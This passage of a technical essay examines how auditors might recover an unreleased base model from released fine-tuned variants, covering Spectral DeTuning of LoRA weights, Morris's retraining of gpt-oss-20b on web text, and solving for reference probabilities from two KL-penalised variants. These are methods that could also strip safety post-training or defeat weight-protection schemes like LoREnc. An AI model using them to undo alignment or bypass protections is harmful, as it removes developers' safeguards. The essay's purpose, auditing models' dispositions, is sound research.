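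It also excludes every other wrong base. Suppose a proposed base differs from W by a matrix D of rank *s*, and each true change has rank *r*. The change left over for variant *i* is Mᵢ − D. Its rank is normally *r* + *s*, and it can be lower only if D and Mᵢ have directions in common. Each direction shared by their columns or by their rows lowers the rank by at most one. To bring the rank down to *r*, D must therefore share at least *s* directions with Mᵢ, counting column and row directions together.

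Now suppose that no direction in one variant's change is a combination of directions in the others' changes. D then has *s* column directions and *s* row directions to divide among all the variants, or 2*s* in total. Each variant requires *s*, so D has enough for two. Three would require 3*s*, which is possible only if *s* is zero and the proposed base is W itself. Three variants are therefore enough to determine W at any rank, as long as the matrix is large enough to hold that many separate directions.

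Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, proved a closely related theorem while studying how to prepare a model for later fine-tuning. In their linear model, each task's weights are a shared matrix plus a symmetric low-rank change. They assume unlimited data for each task, which is equivalent to knowing each Wᵢ exactly, as the auditor does. If there are at least three tasks and the changes are linearly independent, the shared matrix is the only exact solution. This somewhat surprised them because earlier theory on learning several tasks together had required the number of tasks to grow with their complexity.

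### Components that every variant shares

The argument fails if the changes overlap. Suppose the developer's safety training adds e₄e₄ᵀ to all three variants in the example, so that each change now has rank two. A base of W + e₄e₄ᵀ fits the variants exactly, with rank-one changes. The true base W and W plus any fraction of e₄e₄ᵀ also fit exactly, with rank-two changes. This is the same shared-shift problem as before, now in the weights, and adding more variants with the same component doesn't solve it.

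Spectral DeTuning would assign the shared component to the base because of how it estimates the rank. An auditor usually doesn't know *r*, so Horwitz and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the variants from one another. The difference Wᵢ − Wⱼ equals Mᵢ − Mⱼ, and its rank can't exceed the sum of the ranks of Mᵢ and Mⱼ. They then find the smallest set of ranks consistent with every pair. This gave the right answer in all of the hundreds of combinations they tested. But a component that every variant contains cancels in every subtraction, so the method would estimate a rank of one in the example, and only the wrong base fits at that rank.

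The method's internal checks can't detect a component shared by all the variants either. An auditor can't measure the error in the recovered weights without the original, but can measure how well the solution fits the variants. In a Stable Diffusion run, the fit and the true error had a correlation of 0.994. With a shared component, however, the fit would be perfect and the error would remain. Horwitz and colleagues also suggest finding the layers that fine-tuning didn't change by looking for those that are identical in every variant. But a layer changed only by an earlier, shared stage of training would also be identical in every variant.

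Sharing only the rows also prevents full recovery of the base matrix. LoRA normally starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. If a developer used the same *A* for every variant and trained only *B*, each change would be *BᵢA*. The auditor could then add *XA* to the base, for any matrix *X* of the right shape, and the remaining changes would still have rank at most *r*. The variants would determine what the original matrix does to inputs that *A* maps to zero, but not what it does to other inputs.

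### How well it worked

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on LoWRA Bench, a benchmark they built from three models whose original weights are public: ViT, an image classifier; Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator; and Mistral-7B-v0.1, a language model. The benchmark has four sets of 15 fine-tuned variants. Each ViT variant was trained on a different classification task. The Stable Diffusion variants are style adapters that the researchers downloaded from a public marketplace, with subjects such as pastry and lava. Mistral has two sets, one from supervised fine-tuning and one from preference training.

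The researchers recovered the original weights from a random subset of variants and repeated this ten times. To measure the error, they took log₁₀ of the mean squared difference from the true weights in each layer, then averaged over layers. Lower is better, and a drop of 2 means a typical weight is ten times closer to its true value.

| Set | Variants used | Error of a single variant | Error of the plain average | Error of Spectral DeTuning |
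|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference-trained | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

Averaging barely helps. Spectral DeTuning brings a typical Mistral weight several thousand times closer to the original than it is in a supervised variant.

The recovered models also behave like the originals. The conference version of *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* reports scores for both Stable Diffusion and Mistral, with lower scores meaning a closer match to the original. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers measured the visual difference between each model's images and the original's. Single variants scored 0.51, the average 0.48 and the recovered model 0.009. For Mistral, they compared the texts each model wrote for 100 prompts with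 the original's, using the logarithm of a distance between their meanings. Single supervised variants scored −0.99, the average −1.01 and the recovered model −9.3. For the preference-trained set, the scores were −3.1, −3.5 and −14.7.

The score of −9.3 has a standard deviation of 6.9 across the ten repetitions, so some draws of 12 variants worked much better than others. Horwitz and colleagues also print the answers to ten randomly chosen prompts for the preference-trained set. The recovered model's text matches the original's in eight answers. Another answer diverges partway through a list of an actor's Broadway roles, and the answer to a request for a list of planets differs from the first word. Tiny errors in the weights can change which word a model samples, and all the text after it may then differ. A rate measured over many prompts should be much less sensitive to this than a word-for-word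 comparison.

The method needs more variants in practice than the theoretical minimum of three. For the preference-trained Mistral set, weight errors were low with fewer than eight variants, but the text matched well only with eight. Recovery is also harder at high ranks. With five ViT variants, the error was −15.6 at rank 8, −13.5 at rank 16 and −4.8 at rank 32, the last being about the same as with a single variant in the main experiment. A second table lists −9.6 at rank 32. Both tables are captioned as using five variants, so one caption is probably wrong.

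At rank 32, the algorithm probably failed to find a solution that exists. Five changes of that rank occupy at most 160 of the 768 directions in ViT's matrices, which leaves ample room for a unique solution. Unequal ranks caused less trouble, with an error of −14.5 for six Stable Diffusion adapters of ranks between 8 and 100.

Computing power is not much of an obstacle. The method treats each layer separately, and the researchers recovered Mistral-7B's base weights in under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

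### Why similar variants were different enough

The Mistral variants were much more alike than the image models' variants. Within each set, they differed only in the random seed and in which 80 per cent of one dataset they trained on, so any two would have shared about four-fifths of their training examples. Independent component analysis requires statistically independent sources, and the changes from fine-tuning clearly weren't independent.

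The errors in the table show this too. If the 12 supervised changes had been unrelated and zero on average, averaging them would have cut the typical squared error by a factor of 12. The actual factor was about 4, so the changes had a good deal in common. For the eight preference-trained variants, averaging cut the error by a factor of about 7, close to the 8 expected if their changes were unrelated and zero on average.

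Recovery still worked because it requires only that no direction in one change be an exact combination of directions in the others. Two strongly correlated changes can still be linearly independent, just as two nearly parallel vectors still span a plane. A common tendency in the changes is a problem only if the auditor could subtract the same nonzero matrix from every change without raising the rank of any of them. The different seeds probably helped, since each variant would have started from its own random *A*, and short training may not move *A* far.

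This makes the variants' weights more useful than their scores. Suppose that all 12 supervised variants became more agreeable by the same amount. Their scores would show only the base rate plus that shift. But each variant's weights may have changed in slightly different directions to produce the same behaviour, and those differences are enough to separate the change from the base.

### Which model the preference-trained variants lead back to

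In the appendix, Horwitz and colleagues write that they first trained 15 supervised models and then continued each one with preference training. If so, the only checkpoint that all the preference-trained variants share is Mistral-7B-v0.1, the true base model. The benchmark also lists it as the original for both sets. The printed samples from the original read like a base model's. For example, when a user asks whether to hire a nanny, it continues with what looks like another parent's forum post.

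The distances don't fit this description. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then preference training should be about as far from the base as one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, or further. But the typical squared distance from the reference weights is 17 times smaller for the preference-trained variants than for the supervised ones. This could be because the researchers added only the low-rank change from preference training to the base weights and left out the one from supervised fine-tuning, but the appendix doesn't settle whether they did.

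If that is what happened, the test was easier than a real case. A variant that contained both changes would differ from the base by a matrix of rank up to 128 instead of 64, and the difference would be larger. The supervised result doesn't have this ambiguity, so it is better evidence that the method can recover a language model's base weights.

A developer would also be more likely to train one supervised model and make several variants from it. The method would then recover that supervised model, which would still be almost as far from the base as the variants are, because supervised fine-tuning usually accounts for most of the distance. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared the stages of post-training in publicly available models and found that the change from reinforcement learning or preference training after supervised fine-tuning was only 0.4 to 17 per cent as large as the total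 change.

### Whether real post-training is low-rank

Horwitz and colleagues did not try to recover a base model from variants made by full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely. They call this the most general case and probably the hardest. Their method could still be useful if full fine-tuning happened to produce nearly low-rank changes, and more recent work makes it possible to check whether it does.

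Qi and colleagues measured the weight changes in 12 sequences of post-training, on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. One of their measures is stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. Stable rank can't exceed the true rank, so it gives a lower bound on the true rank. The last column below shows the size of the total weight change relative to the base weights.

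| Training | Stable rank of the change | Relative size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning only (PRIME-Zero) | 7 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 20 | 3.8 |
| MiMo-7B, reinforcement learning only | 28 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 64 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised | 156 | 7.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, supervised | 200 | 24.8 |
| MiMo-7B, supervised | 382 | 18.9 |

The weight changes from the heavier supervised runs are far from low-rank. The change in MiMo-7B is spread over more directions than the base matrices it modifies, which have stable ranks of about 110 to 183. For models like these, an auditor would have to allow ranks in the hundreds, and Spectral DeTuning already worked poorly at rank 32 with few variants.

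The small values are more encouraging, but a low stable rank isn't enough either. A change can have a low stable rank even if it has thousands of small pieces alongside a few large ones. Spectral DeTuning would capture the large pieces and leave some of the rest in its estimate of the base. That estimate might be good enough for estimating a disposition, which doesn't require exact weights, but someone would have to test this on a model with a public base. Variants trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, such as the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, would be good to test first.

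He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, describe a different pattern. They write a base matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold its output and input directions and Σ holds the strength of each pair, known as the singular values. In the models they studied, post-training multiplied all the main singular values by nearly the same factor α and rotated the input and output directions together by nearly the same rotation Q:

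W(after) ≈ α UQ Σ QᵀVᵀ.

A change of this kind is generally not low-rank. Even without rotation, the change would be (α − 1)W, which has the same rank as W. Knowing the pattern also doesn't identify the base. Rotations and scalings can be undone by other rotations and scalings, so any of the variants could be the base under this formula. The auditor would need a further constraint, such as a reason to believe that the rotations of different variants cancel out on average.

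However, an auditor can closely estimate the base's singular values from a single variant. Qi and colleagues compared the singular values before and after every training step and found a cosine similarity above 0.9999 each time, where 1 means identical proportions. But these values are little help in inferring dispositions, because they are nearly the same in a base model and in an assistant that behaves quite differently. Qi and colleagues also removed the part of each change that rescales existing pairs of directions. In 24 of 25 cases where training had clearly improved the model, this lowered scores on mathematics tests by at most 4.3 points. Most of post-training's effect on behaviour appears to depend on changes in the directions, which an auditor can't separate from the base using a single variant.

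Qi and colleagues also compared the changes that different training recipes made to the same starting model. In seven of eight pairs, the cosine similarity between the two changes was between 0.003 and 0.146. These values are small but all above chance, so even separately trained variants share a slight shift.

The other pair, supervised and reinforcement-learning versions of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.98. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the two versions having the same data and computing budget. A simpler explanation may be that both versions started from Qwen3-14B-Base, whereas the reference they list is Qwen3-14B, the released post-trained model. Both measured changes would then contain the same large difference between the base and the reference. That would also explain why this reinforcement-learning run seems to have changed the weights by 8 per cent, when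 most of the others that started from a base changed them by half a per cent or less.

### Checking that the variants are related

Before trying any of this, an auditor has to establish that the variants share a base model. For LoRA variants, it is enough to subtract their weights from one another, as when estimating ranks. Horwitz and colleagues added an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set made from version 1.5, and could identify it because its difference from every other member had full rank. This test may not work for fully fine-tuned variants, since their differences may have full rank even when they share a base.

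*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) offers a test that works for such models. The test measures the overall size of the weights in each layer of two models and checks whether it rises and falls from layer to layer in the same way in both. Pairs with a common base scored close to 1, clearly higher than pairs of models trained separately or pairs of different-sized models from the same series.

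Their second measure tracks how far the strongest directions in the weights have rotated, with 1 meaning no rotation. Compared with the Llama 3.1 8B base, a model fine-tuned on a tenth of Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, scored 0.976, one fine-tuned on all of it scored 0.889, and Meta's Instruct version scored 0.814. Success on lightly fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a developer's official release.

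### What has followed, and who could use it

Later research has tried to recover other information from LoRA weights. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates the number of fine-tuning examples from the size and structure of the low-rank change. Spectral DeTuning seems to have had no successor for some time. In *LoREnc* (2026), Ahn, Kwon and colleagues still treated it as the state of the art in weight recovery and designed a defence against it.

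LoREnc is meant for models that run on a customer's phone or computer, where the customer can read the files. By default, it removes the four strongest pieces of each weight matrix and publishes the rest. It then adds the missing pieces to each LoRA adapter and keeps the most important part of every adapter in secure hardware. An authorised device combines everything as it runs and gets the same output as before. Without the secure part, Llama 3 produces nonsense, and GPT-2 repeats the same word and quotation mark.

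The defence deliberately creates a shared component. Nearly the same pieces are missing from everything an attacker can read, so comparing adapters doesn't recover them. When Ahn and colleagues ran Spectral DeTuning on protected Stable Diffusion files, the error stayed high however many adapters they used. They claim practical resistance but don't claim to prove that recovery is impossible, and they exclude attacks that extract the keys. An attacker who obtained several fully restored variants would be back in the situation Horwitz and colleagues studied.

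The protected model is also vulnerable to ordinary retraining. Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned it on up to 100,000 examples and scored how well its images matched their prompts. The score rose from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original model. Retraining therefore recovered about three-quarters of the score lost to the defence, although they describe the result as far below the original.

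Auditors are limited more by the scarcity of suitable models than by defences. Horwitz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no foundation model that came in several versions and used LoRA for its alignment training. They noted that model families and LoRA training were both becoming common, and warned developers against combining them. Public marketplaces offer thousands of LoRA variants of popular models, but outsiders made most of them from released checkpoints, so applying Spectral DeTuning to those would only recover weights that anyone can already download.

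The method would be most useful where a company built several products by applying LoRA separately to one unreleased base, then published the merged weights. But Phi-4 and gpt-oss each have only one general-purpose variant of their base, so an auditor has no second set of weights to subtract. The auditor can only train the released checkpoint further and see whether it starts to behave like a base model again.

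## Retraining one released checkpoint to predict ordinary text

An auditor who has only one variant of a base model, and so can't compare variants, can still train that one further. In August 2025, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, briefly trained gpt-oss-20b on ordinary web text until it continued documents as a base model would. He published the result as gpt-oss-20b-base. If it behaves like the original base model, which OpenAI kept private, an auditor could measure the original's dispositions by testing Morris's model.

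### Why a small change might be enough

Morris first tried to get base-like text out of gpt-oss with prompts alone, which didn't work. VentureBeat reports that he changed his approach after talking to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The new idea was that most of what a model learns in pretraining is probably still in its weights after post-training. If so, a small further change might bring back the old behaviour.

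Post-training sometimes changes the weights very little. *Shadow-FT* (2025) reports an average difference of under 2 per cent between the base and instruction-tuned weights of Llama 3.1 8B. But Qi and colleagues measured a change of almost 25 per cent during the supervised stage of Olmo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model like gpt-oss. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same measurement for gpt-oss.

Training on web text may not recover the base model, even if post-training changed the weights only slightly. An equally small change, the same one with the opposite sign, would undo the post-training. But training on web text moves the weights in whatever direction makes that text more probable, which may lead away from the base.

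Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models return to an earlier state more easily than they move to a later one. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), the source of the elasticity theory, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive stages of fine-tuning and found that training a later version towards an earlier one gave a lower loss than training in the other direction. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that new data can weaken earlier safety training without opposing it, since general instruction data with no particular connection to safety also had this effect.

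*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a retrained model with its actual base. The researchers fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model on insecure code, which made it misbehave more widely. They then computed the probability that all three models gave to certain harmful responses. It was low for the instruction-tuned model and much higher for both the base and the retrained model. The researchers suggest that the retrained model had partly reverted to its base. This is plausible, but the probabilities could be similar for different reasons, and the comparison covers only one kind of text.

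### What Morris claimed and observed

Morris told critics that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error". He meant the base model's output probabilities and wasn't claiming to have recovered its weights. His model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, makes a weaker claim, describing a model fine-tuned "to function as a base model".

He was right not to claim that he had recovered the base model's weights. Horwitz and colleagues recovered weights exactly, but their method needs several fine-tuned variants, and he had only one. OpenAI also post-trained gpt-oss with over 90 per cent of its weights rounded to about four bits each, which probably discarded detail that the base weights contained.

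*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) showed that fine-tuning can restore a model's behaviour on a test without restoring its original weights. Working with models whose original weights were available, the researchers edited the weights to change behaviour, in some runs by removing one direction entirely, and then fine-tuned the edited models. Behaviour recovered, but fine-tuning mostly didn't reverse the edit. In the six runs that removed a direction entirely, the component that fine-tuning put back along that direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the original component, where 1 would mean that the two pointed the same way.

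Morris supports the claim about probabilities mostly with samples from the model. When he gave it a question about the capital of France, it continued with more trivia questions, as a quiz page might. It followed a greeting with a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry, and it continued the start of a web address into a long advertising link. A base model could plausibly write all of these.

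The samples also include the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The model supplied the next three lines almost correctly, ending with "outgimbling" instead of "outgrabe", and then made up its own lines. In other short tests, Morris found it could reproduce three of six book excerpts word for word.

The retrained model kept some assistant behaviour. It sometimes still replied like a polite chatbot when a prompt was written as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. With gpt-oss's original chat format, it could still work through reasoning tasks, though less well than before retraining.

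### Three influences on the same output

Anything that gpt-oss-20b-base writes may reflect pretraining, whatever post-training is left, or the new web text. Suppose that an auditor measures how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim, and finds a rate of 30 per cent in the released model and 40 per cent after retraining. All four of these histories fit both measurements:

| Base rate (%) | Shift from post-training | Shift left after retraining | Effect of the new text | Rate after retraining (%) |
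|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | −30 | −20 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | +10 | 40 |
| 20 | +10 | 0 | +20 | 40 |

In the first row, the retrained model's rate exactly matches the base model's, while in the last row, retraining has moved the model further from its base. Testing more prompts wouldn't help the auditor tell which row is correct.

Fluent web text is weak evidence that retraining restored the base model, because the model was retrained to produce such text. It must have learned English and the facts in its samples earlier, since it had too little retraining to learn them then. But it could have learned to continue a greeting as a reader's comment from the new text, and a model with a very different base would probably learn to do the same.

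The training loss has the same weakness. Write *w* for the distribution of the web text, *q* for the retrained model's probabilities and *p* for those of OpenAI's base model. The average loss on the web text is

H(*w*) + KL(*w*‖*q*).

H(*w*) is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable the text itself is, and training can't change it. Training reduces the second term, KL(*w*‖*q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. The "error" in Morris's claim is a different quantity, such as KL(*p*‖*q*), the average of log *p* − log *q* over text generated by the base model. Both divergences can be close to zero only if the base model's probabilities, *p*, were close to those of this web text. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the error without *p*, so "some error" could mean almost any amount.

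Recall is better evidence than style of what the model learned before retraining. If the model reproduces word for word a passage that isn't in the retraining text, it must have learned that passage earlier. The retraining text came from a public web dataset, so a researcher could search it for the six excerpts. "Jabberwocky" is a poor test because many web pages quote it.

However, recall of a passage shows only that the memory survived. Retraining may still not have restored the base model's probabilities. The released gpt-oss-20b needs the same test, since it may also complete some of the excerpts when given their openings. No one knows how many of the six the base model would have recalled. The sample is also very small. Even if the six excerpts were a random sample of books, recalling three would be compatible with a true recall rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. Memorised passages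 also provide little evidence about whether the base model tended to flatter or deceive.

The remaining assistant behaviour is evidence that some post-training is still there, but a base model might also continue a chatbot dialogue politely. OpenAI's pretraining data run to June 2024, by which time the web contained many chatbot transcripts. The model can also still reason in gpt-oss's own chat format, which is harder to explain this way. OpenAI made that format for training these models, and Morris's retraining didn't use it. Unless OpenAI also used it in midtraining, the ability almost certainly comes from post-training.

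This suggests that retraining mainly changed the model's default behavior on prompts that don't look like chats. That is a problem for an auditor, because a disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way on a particular kind of prompt. To test whether a model flatters users or gives in to them, the auditor has to write a prompt that resembles a conversation, and leftover post-training has the most influence on such prompts. Prompts that look like web pages avoid some of that influence, but the retraining text has its strongest effect there.

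It's also hard to know when to stop training. *Alignment Dynamics* had the original models' scores, so after reversing a stage of training it could pick the checkpoint that came closest to them. Morris had no such scores. He could stop when the text looked right, but the rate of flattery might reach the base model's level earlier or later, and the rate of deception might reach it at a different point.

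Checkpoints that match perfectly on the tested behaviour can still differ in their latent dispositions. When the same researchers repeated the original fine-tuning on their matched checkpoints, those that had first received more of it relearned it faster. This happened with film reviews, safety training and training that made models broadly misaligned. The researchers therefore advise against auditing alignment "by behavior alone". They studied only supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning for gpt-oss, and it is unknown how much of its effect would remain after retraining.

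### Whether gpt-oss had an ordinary web-text base

Morris's approach assumes that the base model wrote something like ordinary web text. OpenAI describes the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, but its model card doesn't give the proportion of synthetic text.

Some outsiders suspect the proportion was high. Sean Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, bets that OpenAI used heavily filtered or synthetic data, as Microsoft did for its Phi models. He points out that gpt-oss does well on many benchmarks but knows little about popular culture, and that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Phi series, moved to OpenAI in late 2024. Goedecke is speculating, and writes that he has no inside knowledge. The model's weak knowledge of popular culture could also come from ordinary filtering or its small size.

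If he is right, though, training on web text would have given gpt-oss behavior that its base model never had. The real base might continue a question about the capital of France with a textbook answer, and learning to write quiz pages would have made Morris's model less like it. The three recalled book excerpts suggest that the pretraining data included at least some text written by people, but they don't show how much, and the passages could have come from quotations on websites.

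### The missing control

The obvious check is to apply the procedure to a released assistant whose base model is public and compare the result with that base. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to study extraction on instruction-tuned models such as Qwen's. As of early December 2026, he doesn't appear to have published that comparison, and nobody else seems to have published a run of his procedure on such a model.

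Qwen would be an awkward choice for testing some dispositions. *Alignment Dynamics* left Qwen3-8B-Base out of its safety tests on the grounds that the released base was already safety-aligned. A retrained Qwen assistant could therefore match that base on refusals while keeping most of its safety training. Morris planned to use Qwen models that don't reason before answering, so a good result might not carry over to gpt-oss.

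Better candidates for this retraining now exist. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studies how post-training changes models internally, lists three base models whose developers released checkpoints after each stage of post-training: OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Olmo 3's Think variant is probably the closest to gpt-oss because it also reasons before answering. Comparing a retrained model with the intermediate checkpoints would show whether retraining brings it back to its base or only to the supervised stage.

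A useful experiment would compare at least four models:

- the public base
- the released assistant
- the assistant after training on web text
- the base after the same training on web text

The last of these separates the effect of the new text from that of leftover post-training. If the two retrained models behave alike but differ from the original base, the new text is the likely cause. If they differ from each other, some effects of post-training have probably survived. The retraining would succeed if the retrained assistant matched the original base on flattery, deception and whatever else the auditor wants to measure, whether prompts look like conversations or documents. Fine-tuning the original base and the retrained assistant identically afterwards would also test their latent dispositions.

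The experiment would also need a standard for what counts as close enough. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), a study of making models forget, needed a similar standard. It trained models on two sets of invented facts, tried to remove one set, and compared the results with reference models trained on the same material without that set. Because each training run gives a slightly different model, it repeated the reference training and used the spread between runs to judge which differences were too small to count. Someone testing Morris's procedure could likewise retrain the public base several times and use the spread in its rates as the standard.

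One success would still show only that the procedure works for that model and that kind of post-training. Tice and colleagues' four models would be a harder test because they had identical post-training but very different base models. An auditor would have good reason to trust the procedure if retraining on the same web text brought the rate of misaligned choices back up to about 50 per cent in the model pretrained with extra documents on misaligned AI, and back down to about 9 per cent in the one pretrained with extra documents on well-behaved AI. If both models ended up at a similar rate, it would mostly reflect the web text.

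## Calculating base probabilities from two related aligned models

Morris could not say how close his retrained model came to OpenAI's base model, because he did not have the base model's output probabilities. An auditor could calculate such probabilities without training anything in one special case, when a developer has trained two variants from the same starting model towards the same goal, but with different limits on how far they could move from that model. The calculation requires only the variants' output probabilities, not their weights.

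### The penalty and its ideal solution

Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward that a response *y* to a prompt *x* earns in reinforcement learning. Training on reward alone can produce strange responses that happen to score well, so many developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π₀. They then train the model π to maximise

average reward − β KL(π‖π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps π close to π₀. The best possible solution is

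π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*),

where Z(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training therefore multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Write π* for the solution above. Taking its logarithm gives *r* = β(log π* − log π₀ + log Z), and substituting this into the objective turns it into

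β log Z(*x*) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never above zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit the formula to earlier work and use it to build DPO, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. Ideally, two DPO runs on the same preference pairs would correspond to the same reward even if they used different values of β.

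### Solving for the reference model

Suppose a developer trains two variants with the same reward and the same reference, but with penalties β₁ and β₂. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β₁ log π₁ = β₁ log π₀ + *r* − β₁ log Z₁

β₂ log π₂ = β₂ log π₀ + *r* − β₂ log Z₂.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward, and so

log π₀ = (β₁ log π₁ − β₂ log π₂) / (β₁ − β₂) + constant.

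The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two responses.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relation in the other direction. It starts with the reference model and one aligned variant, and calculates how a variant trained with a different β would behave. At each token, the method adds the two models' logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities), with weight λ on the aligned model and 1 − λ on the reference. Setting λ to 0.5 imitates a variant trained with twice the β. Developers can then try different strengths of alignment during generation without training a new model for each one.

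### An example with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model chooses A 60 per cent of the time. The log-odds of A are then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The developer's reward for A is one unit lower than for B.

| Model | β | Log-odds of A | Probability of A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.405 | 60 |
| Variant 1 | 1 | −0.595 | 36 |
| Variant 2 | 0.5 | −1.595 | 17 |

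The auditor sees only the two variants and calculates

(1 × (−0.595) − 0.5 × (−1.595)) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.405,

which is the correct value. Both variants prefer B, and an average of their probabilities would suggest a base rate of 26 per cent, but the calculation correctly shows that the reference prefers A.

The estimate depends heavily on β, though. If the auditor believes that β₂ is 0.6, the same observations give log-odds of 0.905, or a probability of 71 per cent.

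Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, because doubling both leaves the answer unchanged. But the auditor can't infer that ratio from the variants' outputs. Assuming a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2 gives a reference probability of 80 per cent, and assuming a very large ratio gives 36 per cent. For each of these ratios, there is a reward that reproduces both variants exactly. A third variant with the same reward and a known β would provide a check, because it would give the auditor three equations for two unknowns. The auditor could also calculate the ratio from one question for which the developer had disclosed the reference model's probabilities, then use it for every other question.

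### How errors grow

Even with the right penalties, the auditor has to measure the variants' log-odds. If the two measurements have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error in the estimate has standard deviation

σ √(β₁² + β₂²) / |β₁ − β₂|.

The denominator shrinks as the penalties approach each other. The table shows the effect for β₁ = 1 and σ = 0.1, giving the range within one standard deviation of the true 60 per cent.

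| β₂ | Error multiplied by | Estimated probability of A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 57–63 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 55–65 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 44–74 |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 28–85 |
| 0.95 | 27.6 | 9–96 |

An auditor could estimate the log-odds by counting 1,000 answers from each variant. In the original example, with penalties of 1 and 0.5, the result would have a standard error of about 0.16, which is small enough to conclude that the reference model prefers A. If β₂ were 0.9, the auditor would need about 33 times as many answers to get the same standard error.

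Penalties that are far apart make the second variant harder to measure. With β₂ at 0.1, the second variant would choose A about 7 times in 100,000, so 1,000 answers would probably include no A's. But its log-odds have little weight in the formula, so an error of one unit in them would change the estimate by only 0.11.

### Which models reveal their probabilities

Anyone with a model's weights can calculate probabilities directly instead of counting sampled answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for models asked to pick a random whole number. For each number, Ansari added the probabilities of its spellings with and without a leading space, and included the probability that the model stops afterwards, because otherwise the probability of "1" would include answers such as "17". Small measurement errors remain. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number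 formats, the distributions at the standard sampling temperature differed by a median of 0.019 in total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal.

Users of hosted models get much less. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested the model endpoints available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23 per cent returned log probabilities, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a maximum of 20 for OpenAI's Responses API. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), Google's native Gemini interface returned none, although its Vertex AI service did return them.

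The returned values also vary between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with others. Averaging repeated requests reduces this error. The cut-off is a more serious problem, because an answer that a strongly aligned variant has made very unlikely may not be in the list. The auditor then knows only that its probability is below the lowest one listed. Using that lowest probability in the formula gives a minimum for the answer's log-odds in the reference, if the weaker variant still lists the answer.

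Hosted interfaces also return probabilities only for text the model writes, so they are mainly useful for questions with very short answers. With the weights, an auditor can calculate the probability of any complete response under both variants and apply the formula to it. Generating new text as the reference would is harder, because the auditor would have to combine the variants' probabilities one token at a time, as Liu and colleagues do. This is only approximate because the formula applies to whole responses. How much a variant raises or lowers a token's probability depends on the rewards of every possible continuation, and that effect doesn't simply double when β is halved.

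### When the rewards differ

If the variants have different, unknown rewards, subtracting one equation from the other no longer cancels them. With *n* variants, the auditor has *n* equations but *n* + 1 unknown functions: a reward for each variant and the reference they share. Adding variants doesn't close this gap, because each new equation includes another unknown reward.

The reference is then completely undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula as

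*r* = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z,

which gives a reward for any reference the auditor cares to propose. In the example, a reference that chooses A half the time fits if the reward differences are −0.60 and −0.80. One that chooses A 90 per cent of the time fits if they are −2.79 and −1.90. A company that trains one variant to chat and another to write code would leave an outside auditor in this position.

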